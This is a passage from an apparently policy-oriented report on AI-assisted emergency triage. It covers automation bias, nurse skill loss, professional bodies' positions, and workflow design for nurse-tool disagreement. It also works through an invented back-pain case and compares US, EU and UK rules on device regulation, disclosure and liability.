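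Explanations have done little to help people tell good advice from bad. In Laxar and colleagues' study, only one of the two systems gave reasons for its estimates, and their influence on physicians did not differ significantly. In Morey and colleagues' study, some participants saw notes on the relevant patient data beside the prediction. The notes had little effect once a solid red bar showed the predicted risk, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

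Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping clinicians recognize errors. Nurses still want to know how a tool works, and one told Mao and colleagues that the problem was not distrust of AI but not knowing "what its judgment logic is." The hospital can explain this in training by listing the tool's inputs, the outcome it predicts and its known weaknesses.

An explanation is most useful when the nurse can check it quickly. If someone types an oxygen saturation of 82% instead of 92%, and the screen shows that figure as the reason for a high risk, the nurse can spot the error at once. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* had fewer concerns about summaries of patient information than about recommendations. A line such as "discharged from intensive care nine days ago" gives the nurse a fact to weigh, although summaries can also be wrong or incomplete.

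### Loss of skill

Nurses who rely on a tool may get worse at triage without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers began using it routinely. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, and it had no comparison group, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

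It is unclear how much using the tool would weaken nurses' triage skills. Nurses who enter a triage level before seeing the tool's recommendation keep practicing the whole decision, but if they see the recommendation first, they practice only deciding whether to accept it. The concern is greater for new nurses, who may never acquire the skill. A hospital can check for skill loss by having nurses triage some patients without the tool each year and having another nurse review the levels they assign. These exercises would also prepare staff for computer outages.

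### Arguments from hospitals, professional bodies and unions

Supporters of AI triage argue that nurses miss too many sick patients and that software can find them. In *Can Application of Artificial Intelligence Improve ED Triage Performance?*, Waligora, Sherwin and Soucy make this case for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine. They conclude that many AI models predict critical care and hospitalization better than conventional triage, but call the advantage "cohort specific." A hospital therefore can't assume the advantage will hold for its own patients.

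The Emergency Nurses Association allows validated AI to support triage but not to replace the judgment and real-time involvement of a competent clinician. Its position statement, *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), describes the evidence on accuracy as mixed. The favorable evidence includes the KATE test, two of whose authors also helped write the association's ESI handbook. The statement also cites research in which AI tended to overtriage, which could delay care for truly urgent patients.

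Proehl also argues that AI and a clinician predict better together because they use more data. In the Mount Sinai study, nurses added little to the model's predictions of admission, but they should add more to judgments about who can't wait, because the patient's appearance matters more for those judgments. The statement's claim that machine learning eliminates biases is harder to defend, because adding a few words changed language models' triage levels.

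Emergency physicians' organizations want a "human in the loop." In their *Statement of Principles* (2026), the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other groups say that emergency physicians must retain authority over care and lead the governance of AI. The American Nurses Association (2026) calls for nurse-led guardrails instead. At triage, a nurse usually decides before any physician has met the patient, so a committee without triage nurses would set rules for work that its members rarely do. Human authority is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people in the experiments above had the final say and still followed wrong advice.

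In Britain, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Position Statement regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that clinicians must be able to overrule a tool, so its findings must be explainable. The experiments give little support to that inference. A nurse can overrule a tool based on facts it lacks, without knowing how it reached its answer. The college's demand for a written procedure on disagreements is more practical. Its newer statement, *RCEM Position Statement* (2025), covers only trainees' reflective writing.

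The strongest opposition comes from National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*. The union argues that algorithms often miss signs such as skin tone or the smell of a patient's breath. That is a good reason to keep a nurse at the triage desk, but not to reject a tool's warning about a medication the nurse had no time to look up. The union also warns that nurses may lose their licenses over a model's mistakes while managers and software companies refuse liability. A hospital can promise not to discipline nurses for overruling a tool, but that promise doesn't bind courts or licensing boards.

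In 2024 a union official told Fierce Healthcare that claims of improved safety were "not grounded in any type of evidence whatsoever." The TriageGO study has since provided weak evidence for them. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports on the union's survey of 2,300 nurses. About half worked at facilities that use algorithms to determine patient acuity, and about two-thirds said the computer's measure didn't match their own assessment. But the union says acuity scores mainly guide staffing, so the survey doesn't test triage tools. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the nurse or the computer was right.

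ECRI, a nonprofit patient-safety organization, ranked AI-assisted diagnosis as its top safety concern for 2026. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* (2026) warns of overreliance and recommends clear policies, training and recording when AI informed a decision. ECRI also ranked chatbot misuse as the year's top health technology hazard. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) notes that staff increasingly use chatbots, although nobody has validated them for care. Hospitals therefore need a rule for nurses who enter patients' symptoms into chatbots such as ChatGPT, even if they have not bought a triage tool.

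### Designing for disagreement

Having the nurse enter a triage level before the tool's answer appears is a precaution against automation bias. It also records what the nurse would have done alone, which the hospital needs in order to measure the tool's effect. The X-ray readers and the physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study all answered before seeing advice, and the advice changed their answers much less than it changed the radiologists'. However, the tasks differed too much to attribute this to the order alone. Entering a level first adds little time if the tool's answer appears immediately afterward.

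With *one-way escalation*, the more urgent of the nurse's and the tool's levels stands unless a second clinician agrees to lower it. The tool then can't correct overtriage, and the hospital may lose much of the time it would save by moving patients to levels 4 and 5. A compromise is to let the tool suggest moves in either direction among levels 3 to 5, but never out of levels 1 and 2. The hospital would then have to watch for critical patients who end up at levels 4 and 5.

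Recording nurses' reasons helps a hospital learn from disagreements with the tool, but a form that appears only when the nurse disagrees makes agreeing easier. The effort required should depend on the risk. A nurse who keeps a less urgent level than the tool suggests should give a short reason, while one who chooses a more urgent level should only have to tap an option such as "appearance" or "wrong data entered," and the patient should not wait for it. If half of these taps are "appearance," the hospital has learned that the tool lacks information nurses get by looking at the patient.

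Nurses must also believe that they may overrule the tool. Before introducing KATE, managers at UMass Memorial worked with the nurses' union and assured nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding it, according to TechTarget. That assurance should also cover instructions from colleagues that repeat the tool's advice, because disagreeing with software is harder once a senior colleague has repeated what it advised. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Nevada emergency department where a sepsis flag led the charge nurse to tell a colleague, Adam Hart, to take the patient to a room immediately.

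UMass Memorial liked KATE partly because nurses needed no additional training, whereas ACEP makes physician training a condition of deployment. General courses may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, yet those given deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately. More specific instruction worked in a flight-simulator study cited in *Check the box!*, where people who had learned about automation bias and the need to verify the system did better than those who had not. Crews of two, however, were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

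Triage training should therefore include cases that the tool gets wrong. A hospital could give each nurse 20 past cases with the tool's real answers, five of them wrong, with some rating the patient as too urgent and others as not urgent enough. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor machine performance for the same reason. Before any patient depends on nurses' checks, the hospital would know which errors they catch.

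Finally, somebody has to be free to respond to the tool's flags. If a reassessment takes five minutes, eight flags a day take 40 minutes, much of it probably during the evening rush. If no one can leave the desk at 3 a.m., a waiting-room alert only creates a record that the department was warned. The hospital should name the person who answers each flag, set a time limit and say who takes over when that person is busy.

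### When the tool says level 4 and the nurse says level 2

Jonas, an invented 46-year-old patient, walks in with back pain. His heart rate is 88, his blood pressure and oxygen saturation are normal, and he has no medical problems on file. The tool estimates a 1% risk of critical illness and recommends level 4. But the nurse sees that he is gray and sweating, and he says the pain began suddenly, as if something had torn. The nurse suspects a torn aorta and chooses level 2.

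The tool's estimate may be perfectly calibrated, but the nurse knows more about Jonas. Suppose that his color and the sudden, tearing pain are together 20 times as common among critical patients with the same recorded details as among the others. A risk of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the new information multiplies the odds by 20:

(1/99) × 20 ≈ 0.20, which is a risk of about 17%.

That is far above the 3.2% threshold. The factor of 20 is a guess, but any factor above 3.3 would take Jonas over the threshold. The calculation works only for information that the tool lacks. If the nurse were worried about a fast pulse that the tool had already taken into account, multiplying would count it twice.

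The nurse should keep Jonas at level 2, get him to a bed and then check what was entered into the tool. "Back pain" may have been the closest option on a menu, and a better description of the complaint could change the recommendation. The nurse taps "appearance" and "history" as reasons for keeping level 2. If the charge nurse doubts the level, a second clinician can examine Jonas once he is in the bed.

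The tool's role determines how much depends on the nurse's confidence. A flag-only tool shows no message, because the nurse has chosen the more urgent level. If the tool gives a second opinion, the nurse has to hold to level 2 after seeing a 4. If it recommends first, the nurse sees the 4 before choosing and may look at Jonas less closely. If it assigns levels alone, Jonas gets a 4 and goes to the waiting room.

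If instead the tool assigned level 2 and the nurse assigned level 4, the same rule would move the patient up until a second clinician had reviewed the case. The tool's rating might reflect a recent stay in intensive care that the patient forgot to mention.

Reviewers should judge the nurse's decision by what was known at the desk, not by Jonas's outcome. At a risk of 17%, about five of every six patients like him turn out not to be critically ill, but level 2 is still the correct choice for all six. If reviewers count those five as mistakes, nurses will learn to accept the tool's level 4.

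## Regulatory approval in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the United States, whether a triage tool needs approval depends partly on how easily a nurse can check its advice. American law exempts some software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubts that clinicians can do so when a decision is urgent. A tool that recommends a triage level is therefore probably a medical device there, as it is in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Yet the makers of TriageGO and KATE do not advertise FDA clearance for the triage levels their tools recommend. The EU names emergency triage in its AI Act, but the main duties won't start before December 2027.

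An invented tool called Marlow shows how the rules apply. It estimates a patient's risk of intensive care or death from their age, sex, complaint, medical problems and one set of vital signs. It then recommends a triage level from 1 to 5, with an explanation, before the nurse chooses one.

### The four criteria in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains its current interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance dated January 29, 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows companies which products the agency intends to oversee.

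| The software must | What Marlow does | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not analyze medical images, signals or patterns | Uses one set of vital signs | Probably |
| 2. Display or analyze medical information | Uses the complaint, medical history and vital signs | Yes |
| 3. Support a clinician's decision without directing it | Recommends a single level | Doubtful |
| 4. Let the clinician review the basis for the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | Advises on a decision that may be urgent | Probably not |

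Under criterion 1, a pattern means repeated measurements, so routine vital signs from a single encounter generally don't count as one. Marlow would no longer benefit from this exclusion if it also rechecked patients in the waiting room, because the FDA's guidance classes software that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration as a device. Two sets of vital signs fall somewhere between these cases, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum.

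#### Single recommendations

Criterion 3 allows software to provide a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific diagnostic or treatment output. A triage level such as "Level 2" looks like a specific output, although a vendor could argue that it is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy called *enforcement discretion*. One example is software that sends patients with chronic low back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon. Software that does the same for acute back pain from an injury or another emergency remains under FDA oversight.

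Jonas, the gray and sweating patient with sudden back pain, belongs in the second group. A triage tool can't be limited to the first group, because its purpose is to identify the patients in danger.

#### Urgent decisions and independent review

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the tool's purpose, inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. It also recommends that the screen show relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs. Marlow's maker could do all of this and still fail the criterion, because the FDA doesn't accept software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision". It reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's view that an explanation alone isn't enough.

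The 2022 guidance addressed urgency under criterion 3, but the 2026 version removed it from that criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that many readers wrongly took this to mean that urgent tools were now exempt. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency still counts under criterion 4. Marlow therefore does not qualify for enforcement discretion, which applies only to software that meets every criterion except the third.

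In another example from the guidance, oversight depends on how far ahead a tool predicts. The FDA won't enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that it isn't clear what time frame would be long enough to avoid review. Triage tools usually predict only a short way ahead. TriageGO's definition of emergency surgery, for example, has a 12-hour limit.

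Changing the tool's role may not take it outside the device rules. Software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device, so a tool that only flags possible undertriage would probably be one too. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, such as symptom checkers on phones and kiosks. A screen that only displays facts from the record, such as a recent stay in intensive care, is much more likely to fall outside the rules.

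None of the guidance's examples is a tool that assigns triage levels to arriving patients. Marlow's maker could argue that the statute does not mention urgency, that a nurse can check a fast pulse at a glance, and that most patients at levels 3 to 5 can safely wait. But the tool first has to determine that those patients can wait, and an error in that step is the most likely to cause harm.

### What evidence the FDA would want

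Most devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval. Marlow would probably need De Novo review unless its maker could find a comparable product.

The FDA's *Product Classification* defines "triage" software as an image-processing device that helps to prioritize scans, so Marlow doesn't belong in that category. The category's evidence requirements still suggest what the agency might ask of Marlow. According to Innolitics' *QAS · Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software*, makers must report their test methods, the makeup of the dataset, diagnostic accuracy with confidence intervals, and results for relevant subgroups. They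 must also report how well the software triages scans, for example by showing that clinicians review urgent ones sooner.

If Marlow recognizes 85 of 100 critical patients in a test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so nurses who recognize 80% could be just as good. Narrowing the interval to 3 percentage points either side would take about 540 critical patients, or 27,000 visits if 2% of patients are critically ill.

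### Which products have clearance

TriageGO appears to be on sale without FDA clearance, which companies usually advertise when they have it. Radiometer's *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025) describes it as a decision-support tool available only in the United States and doesn't mention clearance. The company's product page, *Clinical intelligence to support Acute and Critical Care Clinicians*, calls its intensive care software, Etiometry, "FDA-cleared" but doesn't use the term for TriageGO.

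Radiometer also states that TriageGO supports clinical judgment without replacing it, and that nurses must use their own judgment "as the primary factor." This wording closely follows criteria 3 and 4, which suggests that the company considers the tool exempt. The statement supports an exemption but doesn't guarantee one, because the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is.

Mednition announced that KATE Sepsis, a product related to KATE, had received an FDA breakthrough device designation, which buyers could mistake for clearance. The designation gives a company earlier and more frequent contact with the FDA during development, and priority in review. It doesn't mean that the agency has found the product safe and effective. It also covers the detection of sepsis, not the recommendation of ESI levels. A later Medical Device Network report on sepsis products still mentioned only the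 designation and cited a test on past records.

Most of the "triage" products that the FDA has cleared sort scans. Innolitics counts 85 cleared devices in the imaging category, the latest from May 2026. The FDA has since cleared another, which checks CT images of the abdomen and pelvis for nine findings (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). The cleared product that comes closest to rechecking patients in the waiting room may be Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, which received 510(k) clearance in May 2026 (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). None of these products assigns a triage level to an arriving patient.

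A hospital can check a vendor's claim by asking for the FDA submission number and reading the entry, including the intended use, in the agency's public database. If the vendor says its tool is exempt, the hospital should ask for a written analysis of all four criteria and have its own lawyer read the part on urgency. Device status also depends on what the maker intends a product to do, so a nurse who types symptoms into a general chatbot is using software that nobody has reviewed for triage.

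### The EU's AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls or to dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid, and ends with the words "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems." The grammar is awkward, but the natural reading is that software for triaging emergency patients is high-risk, even if a nurse makes the final decision.

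The main duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For Marlow, the duties would include:

- **Risk management.** The provider must identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life, including those from foreseeable misuse. A nurse who accepts level 4 without looking at the patient is an obvious one.
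- **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place of use, and the provider must look for biases. Records from one American hospital would be a weak basis for selling the tool in France.
- **Documentation.** The provider must keep a technical file, build in automatic logs and write instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known limits.
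- **Human oversight.** The design must let the nurse understand those limits, remain aware of automation bias and overrule the tool.
- **Accuracy and security.** The tool must perform consistently and resist errors and attacks.

The EU AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that only improve the result of work a person has already finished. The maker of a second-opinion tool might claim this exemption, but it never applies to systems that profile people. Under EU law, profiling includes automated predictions about a person's health.

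A hospital can itself become a provider, and take on the duties above, if it builds a triage tool for its own use or officially adopts a general-purpose chatbot for triage. The discussion of disclosure and liability covers the separate duties of hospitals that only use a vendor's system.

#### Medical-device classification

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to Marlow, so its maker must comply without waiting for the AI Act. The regulation covers software intended for the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

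A literal reading of Rule 11 could put Marlow in class III, since an undertriaged patient can die. Official EU guidance treats triage as "driving" a patient's care rather than deciding the diagnosis or treatment, which points to class IIb in critical situations. In either class, an independent organization called a *notified body* must assess the product before the maker can put the CE mark on it. The maker must provide clinical evidence, but the rules don't require a randomized trial.

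Marlow is also high-risk under a second route in the AI Act, which covers AI in regulated products, because it needs a notified body. The Council of the European Union explains in its adopted text of the 2026 amendment that the Act applies to such systems together with the relevant product laws. The maker can therefore prepare one technical file, and the notified body can check both sets of requirements in a single assessment.

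#### Which date applies

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

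Marlow fits both descriptions, because Annex III names emergency triage and the tool is also a medical device. Its maker should plan for the earlier date. If a vendor relies on the later date, the hospital should ask the vendor for its legal reasoning, because the tool might not comply during the eight months between the two. The duties generally apply to tools already on the market when they start only if the tools' design later changes significantly, so a hospital that buys in 2027 should write the AI Act's requirements into the contract.

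### The United Kingdom's device rules and NHS standards

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose. Hero Health, which makes software for doctors' practices, says in its *medical device status* that its product isn't a device because it only collects patients' answers for a clinician to review, whereas triage products accredited as devices can mark a request as high priority. This is a vendor's view of its own product, but by the same reasoning Marlow is a device, because it assigns a priority to every patient.

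The British classes are based on older European rules that put much stand-alone software in class I. The manufacturer of a class I product declares that it complies and registers it with the MHRA, and no outside body checks the evidence first. The same version of Marlow could therefore be class IIb in Dublin and class I in Liverpool. The UK government set out plans in 2022 to move riskier software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a hospital there can choose a product that a notified body has assessed. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

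In England, two NHS clinical-safety standards also apply, whatever the software's device class. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organization that introduces the software. Both must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. For Marlow, one entry in the log might be "nurse treats a low recommended level as reassurance," with the possible harm, its likelihood and the measures to prevent it. The manufacturer can't complete this work alone, because the risk depends on who responds to the tool's warnings, including overnight.

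NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. None of these standards requires proof that the tool improves patient outcomes.

The MHRA is still developing its policy on AI. In its AI Airlock program, companies and regulators work through the problems of real AI devices under supervision. In September 2025 the agency announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. This monitoring matters more for class I tools because no outside body checks them for faults before sale.

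### Marlow under all three systems

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a medical device? | Probably, because triage can be urgent | Yes, because it predicts illness to guide care | Very likely, because it assigns priority |
| Who checks it before sale? | The FDA, probably by the De Novo route | A notified body, probably as class IIb | Perhaps only the manufacturer, if it is class I |
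| What rules apply besides device law? | No general federal AI law | The AI Act, from December 2, 2027 on a cautious reading | NHS clinical-safety standards in England |
| What should a hospital ask for? | The FDA submission number, or a written analysis of the four criteria | The CE certificate, with the class and intended purpose | The MHRA registration, hazard log and safety case |

In all three jurisdictions, approval covers only the intended purpose. If Marlow's certificate covers triage recommendations for adults that are reviewed by a nurse, it doesn't cover children or a kiosk that assigns triage levels without a nurse.

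### Are the rules too loose or too strict?

Critics who find the rules too loose can point to the limited clinical evidence for approved products. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three using outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The count would miss unregistered studies. Outcome trials may be less necessary for software that measures something on a scan, but they matter more in triage, where the benefit depends on what nurses do with the advice.

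Software outside the device rules can have even less evidence behind it, because no regulator reviews it before sale. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the new guidance lets more products reach the market without that review. For triage, the larger problem may be that practice does not match the guidance. If the FDA considers urgent triage tools to be devices, it has not explained to hospitals why such a tool can be on sale without any sign of clearance.

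Others argue that the FDA demands more than Congress asked for. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with little basis in the statute and held back useful software. The same objection applies to the focus on urgency, which puts the heaviest burden on tools for the patients who have most to gain. Nurses can also follow the ESI from a printed handbook that needs no FDA approval, despite the undertriage found at Kaiser.

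Delay could therefore lead to deaths, but how many depends on how well the tool works. A department with 200 visits a day, 2% of them by critically ill patients, sees 1,460 such patients a year. If a tool raises the share of them marked urgent by 4.3 percentage points, the rise seen after the TriageGO launch, a year's delay means about 63 more undertriaged patients. If the true effect is 1.3 points, the figure is about 19. If nurses start to rely on the tool and miss patients they would have caught, the delay prevents harm. Only a study with a comparison group can show which of these is true, and a tool can receive FDA clearance or a CE mark without one.

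*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a telemedicine lobby group called for manufacturer accountability and for joint federal and state "sandboxes," in which companies can test products under supervision. The group was responding to an FDA discussion paper on generative AI, so the American rules for triage tools built on language models may change. Supervised testing would suit these tools if regulators required a comparison group, because companies would then get earlier access to patients in exchange for producing the missing evidence.

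## What staff, patients and the public must be told, and who answers for errors

American law gives hospitals little right to information about the triage tools they buy. That right will shrink on December 28, 2026, with the end of a federal rule that requires software companies to show users basic facts about the predictive tools in medical records. Hospitals will still be able to demand those facts in the purchase contract. A few states require hospitals to tell patients that AI took part in their care, but no general rule requires consent before a nurse uses a triage tool. When an undertriaged patient dies, the hospital is most likely to pay damages, because it employs the nurse, chose the tool and runs the waiting room. No reported court decision appears to deal with an AI triage recommendation, so lawyers have to argue from older cases.

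### Who needs to know what

| Audience | What it needs | What the law requires | What guidance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The tool's inputs, the outcome it predicts and its weak spots | EU: instructions, training and authority to overrule. US: nothing specific to triage | Training on each tool |
| Patient | That software took part, who decided, and how to get another assessment | EU: notice and, on request, an explanation. US: notice in a few states | Notice when AI directly affects care |
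| Hospital | Training data, test results by patient group, and what each update changed | EU: instructions that state accuracy and limits. US: a federal label, until December 28, 2026 | A standard "model card" |
| Regulators and the public | Where hospitals use the tool and what has gone wrong | EU: a public register and incident reports. US: reports of deaths, if the tool is a device | Confidential reporting of AI incidents |

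Most of the EU entries come from the AI Act. On a cautious reading, its duties for triage tools start in December 2027. Most of the guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Their joint guidance of September 2025 is voluntary, but a lawyer for a patient's family could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

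### The end of the federal AI label

The label came from a 2023 rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, certified health record software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool. They include who built and paid for it, its intended patients, known risks, training data and test results, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) wanted clinicians to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe. It noted that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

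The label applied only to tools that the record software's maker supplied, which left a gap for triage. If a hospital bought Marlow, the invented triage tool, from another company, the record software had to let staff enter the facts for the label themselves. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes this function. But the rule did not require Marlow's maker to provide those facts.

The new rule, HTI-5, removes the label. ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification program, proposed cutting 34 of the program's 60 criteria in its draft, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version cuts 14 and revises seven. ONC kept its proposed cut on AI. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, or keep that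 work up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The effective date is December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC mainly argues that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care. When it proposed the rule, it said the labels' clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated, according to Reed Smith. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adds that lighter requirements will give developers more time to work on what hospitals need and bring more competitors into the market. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the AI label cost.

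A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label, Nonalgorithmic reports, and some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital's purchasing and safety teams. That fits how hospitals adopt triage tools better, because a committee choosing between two products would read the label's 31 entries, while a nurse with a few minutes per patient would not. The committee could also check the vendor's promises against the entries later. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is the FDA's job, but TriageGO and KATE appear to be on sale without FDA clearance for the triage levels they recommend. For such tools, removing the label leaves no federal body that routinely asks how they perform.

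Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in the purchase contract and again with every update. The contract should also give the hospital the right to see results for each patient group, keep the logs and publish its own findings. Federal law already bars makers of certified record software from silencing users about problems, but that ban might not cover a separate triage company.

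The nurse needs about half a page of information about the tool. For Marlow, it could explain that the tool uses one set of vital signs and has no information about how the patient looks. The tool predicts intensive care admission or death, so it may underrate the urgency of an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. The half page should also give the number of critical patients the tool missed in the hospital's own tests and the groups they came from. In the EU, the hospital will have to assign oversight of the tool to people with the training and authority to do it. It must also notify affected staff and their representatives before it starts using the tool.

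### Notice to patients

Texas comes closest of any US state to a general duty to disclose AI use in health care. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The law refers to a patient who is interacting with an AI system, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover a score only the nurse sees. A second Texas law covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, which arguably doesn't include triage. California requires a disclaimer, with directions for reaching a human, when generative AI writes a clinical message to a patient, unless a licensed clinician reads the message first. This rule could apply to a chatbot that questions people in the waiting room, but is unlikely to apply to Marlow.

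Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. A hospital that uses a listed system to help make decisions about people must tell them so. A patient who believes such a decision harmed their health can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties don't apply to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, such as most scan readers.

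A sign at the desk and a line on the registration form could meet most of these duties. Both could read, "Software helps our nurses decide how soon you need a doctor. A nurse makes the decision. If you feel worse, or think we have missed something, tell any member of staff and a nurse will check you again." The last sentence is the most useful because it tells patients what to do if they suspect an error. The hospital has to make sure a nurse is free to do the check.

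Hospitals also need to be careful what they tell patients about waiting times. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury went to a London emergency department. The receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage from a bleed. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital owed patients a duty not to give misleading information about waiting times. A kiosk that displays a wrong estimate would raise the same question, although this case did not involve software.

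### Reports to regulators and the public

A US hospital that learns a medical device may have contributed to a death must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. This duty applies only if the tool is legally a medical device. If the vendor maintains that its triage software isn't one, staff may never think to file a report, and the FDA won't see a pattern across hospitals. The Joint Commission's guidance recommends reporting AI incidents confidentially to independent safety organizations. This helps hospitals learn from each other, but the public doesn't see the reports.

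In the EU, public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system such as Marlow. The assessment describes how often they will use the tool, who it could harm, who oversees it and how people can complain. The hospital then notifies the national authority. Public bodies must also register their use in an EU database. The US has no similar list of emergency departments that use AI for triage.

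Records from a Medicare pilot let outsiders see how often clinicians overruled an AI. Nonalgorithmic describes documents about the pilot, in which AI screens requests for treatment in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so they reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals (22 of every 38). The agency had also sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors without announcing it. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for the records. A hospital could publish similar figures for triage every year, showing how often nurses raised or lowered the tool's triage level and how many critical patients the nurses and the tool each missed.

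### Discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools," according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Fierce Healthcare reports that these include tools for screening and risk prediction. The definition also covers tools that aren't automated, so the rule would still apply to a hospital that went back to the printed ESI.

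The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarizes the rule as requiring hospitals to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools. The rule itself requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use a protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk from each one. Marlow uses age and sex, so the duty covers it. Marlow doesn't use race, although other inputs can stand in for race, as arrival by ambulance did in Zhang's test of GPT-4o-mini. The duty to search for risky inputs doesn't clearly cover such stand-ins, but the general ban on discrimination still applies.

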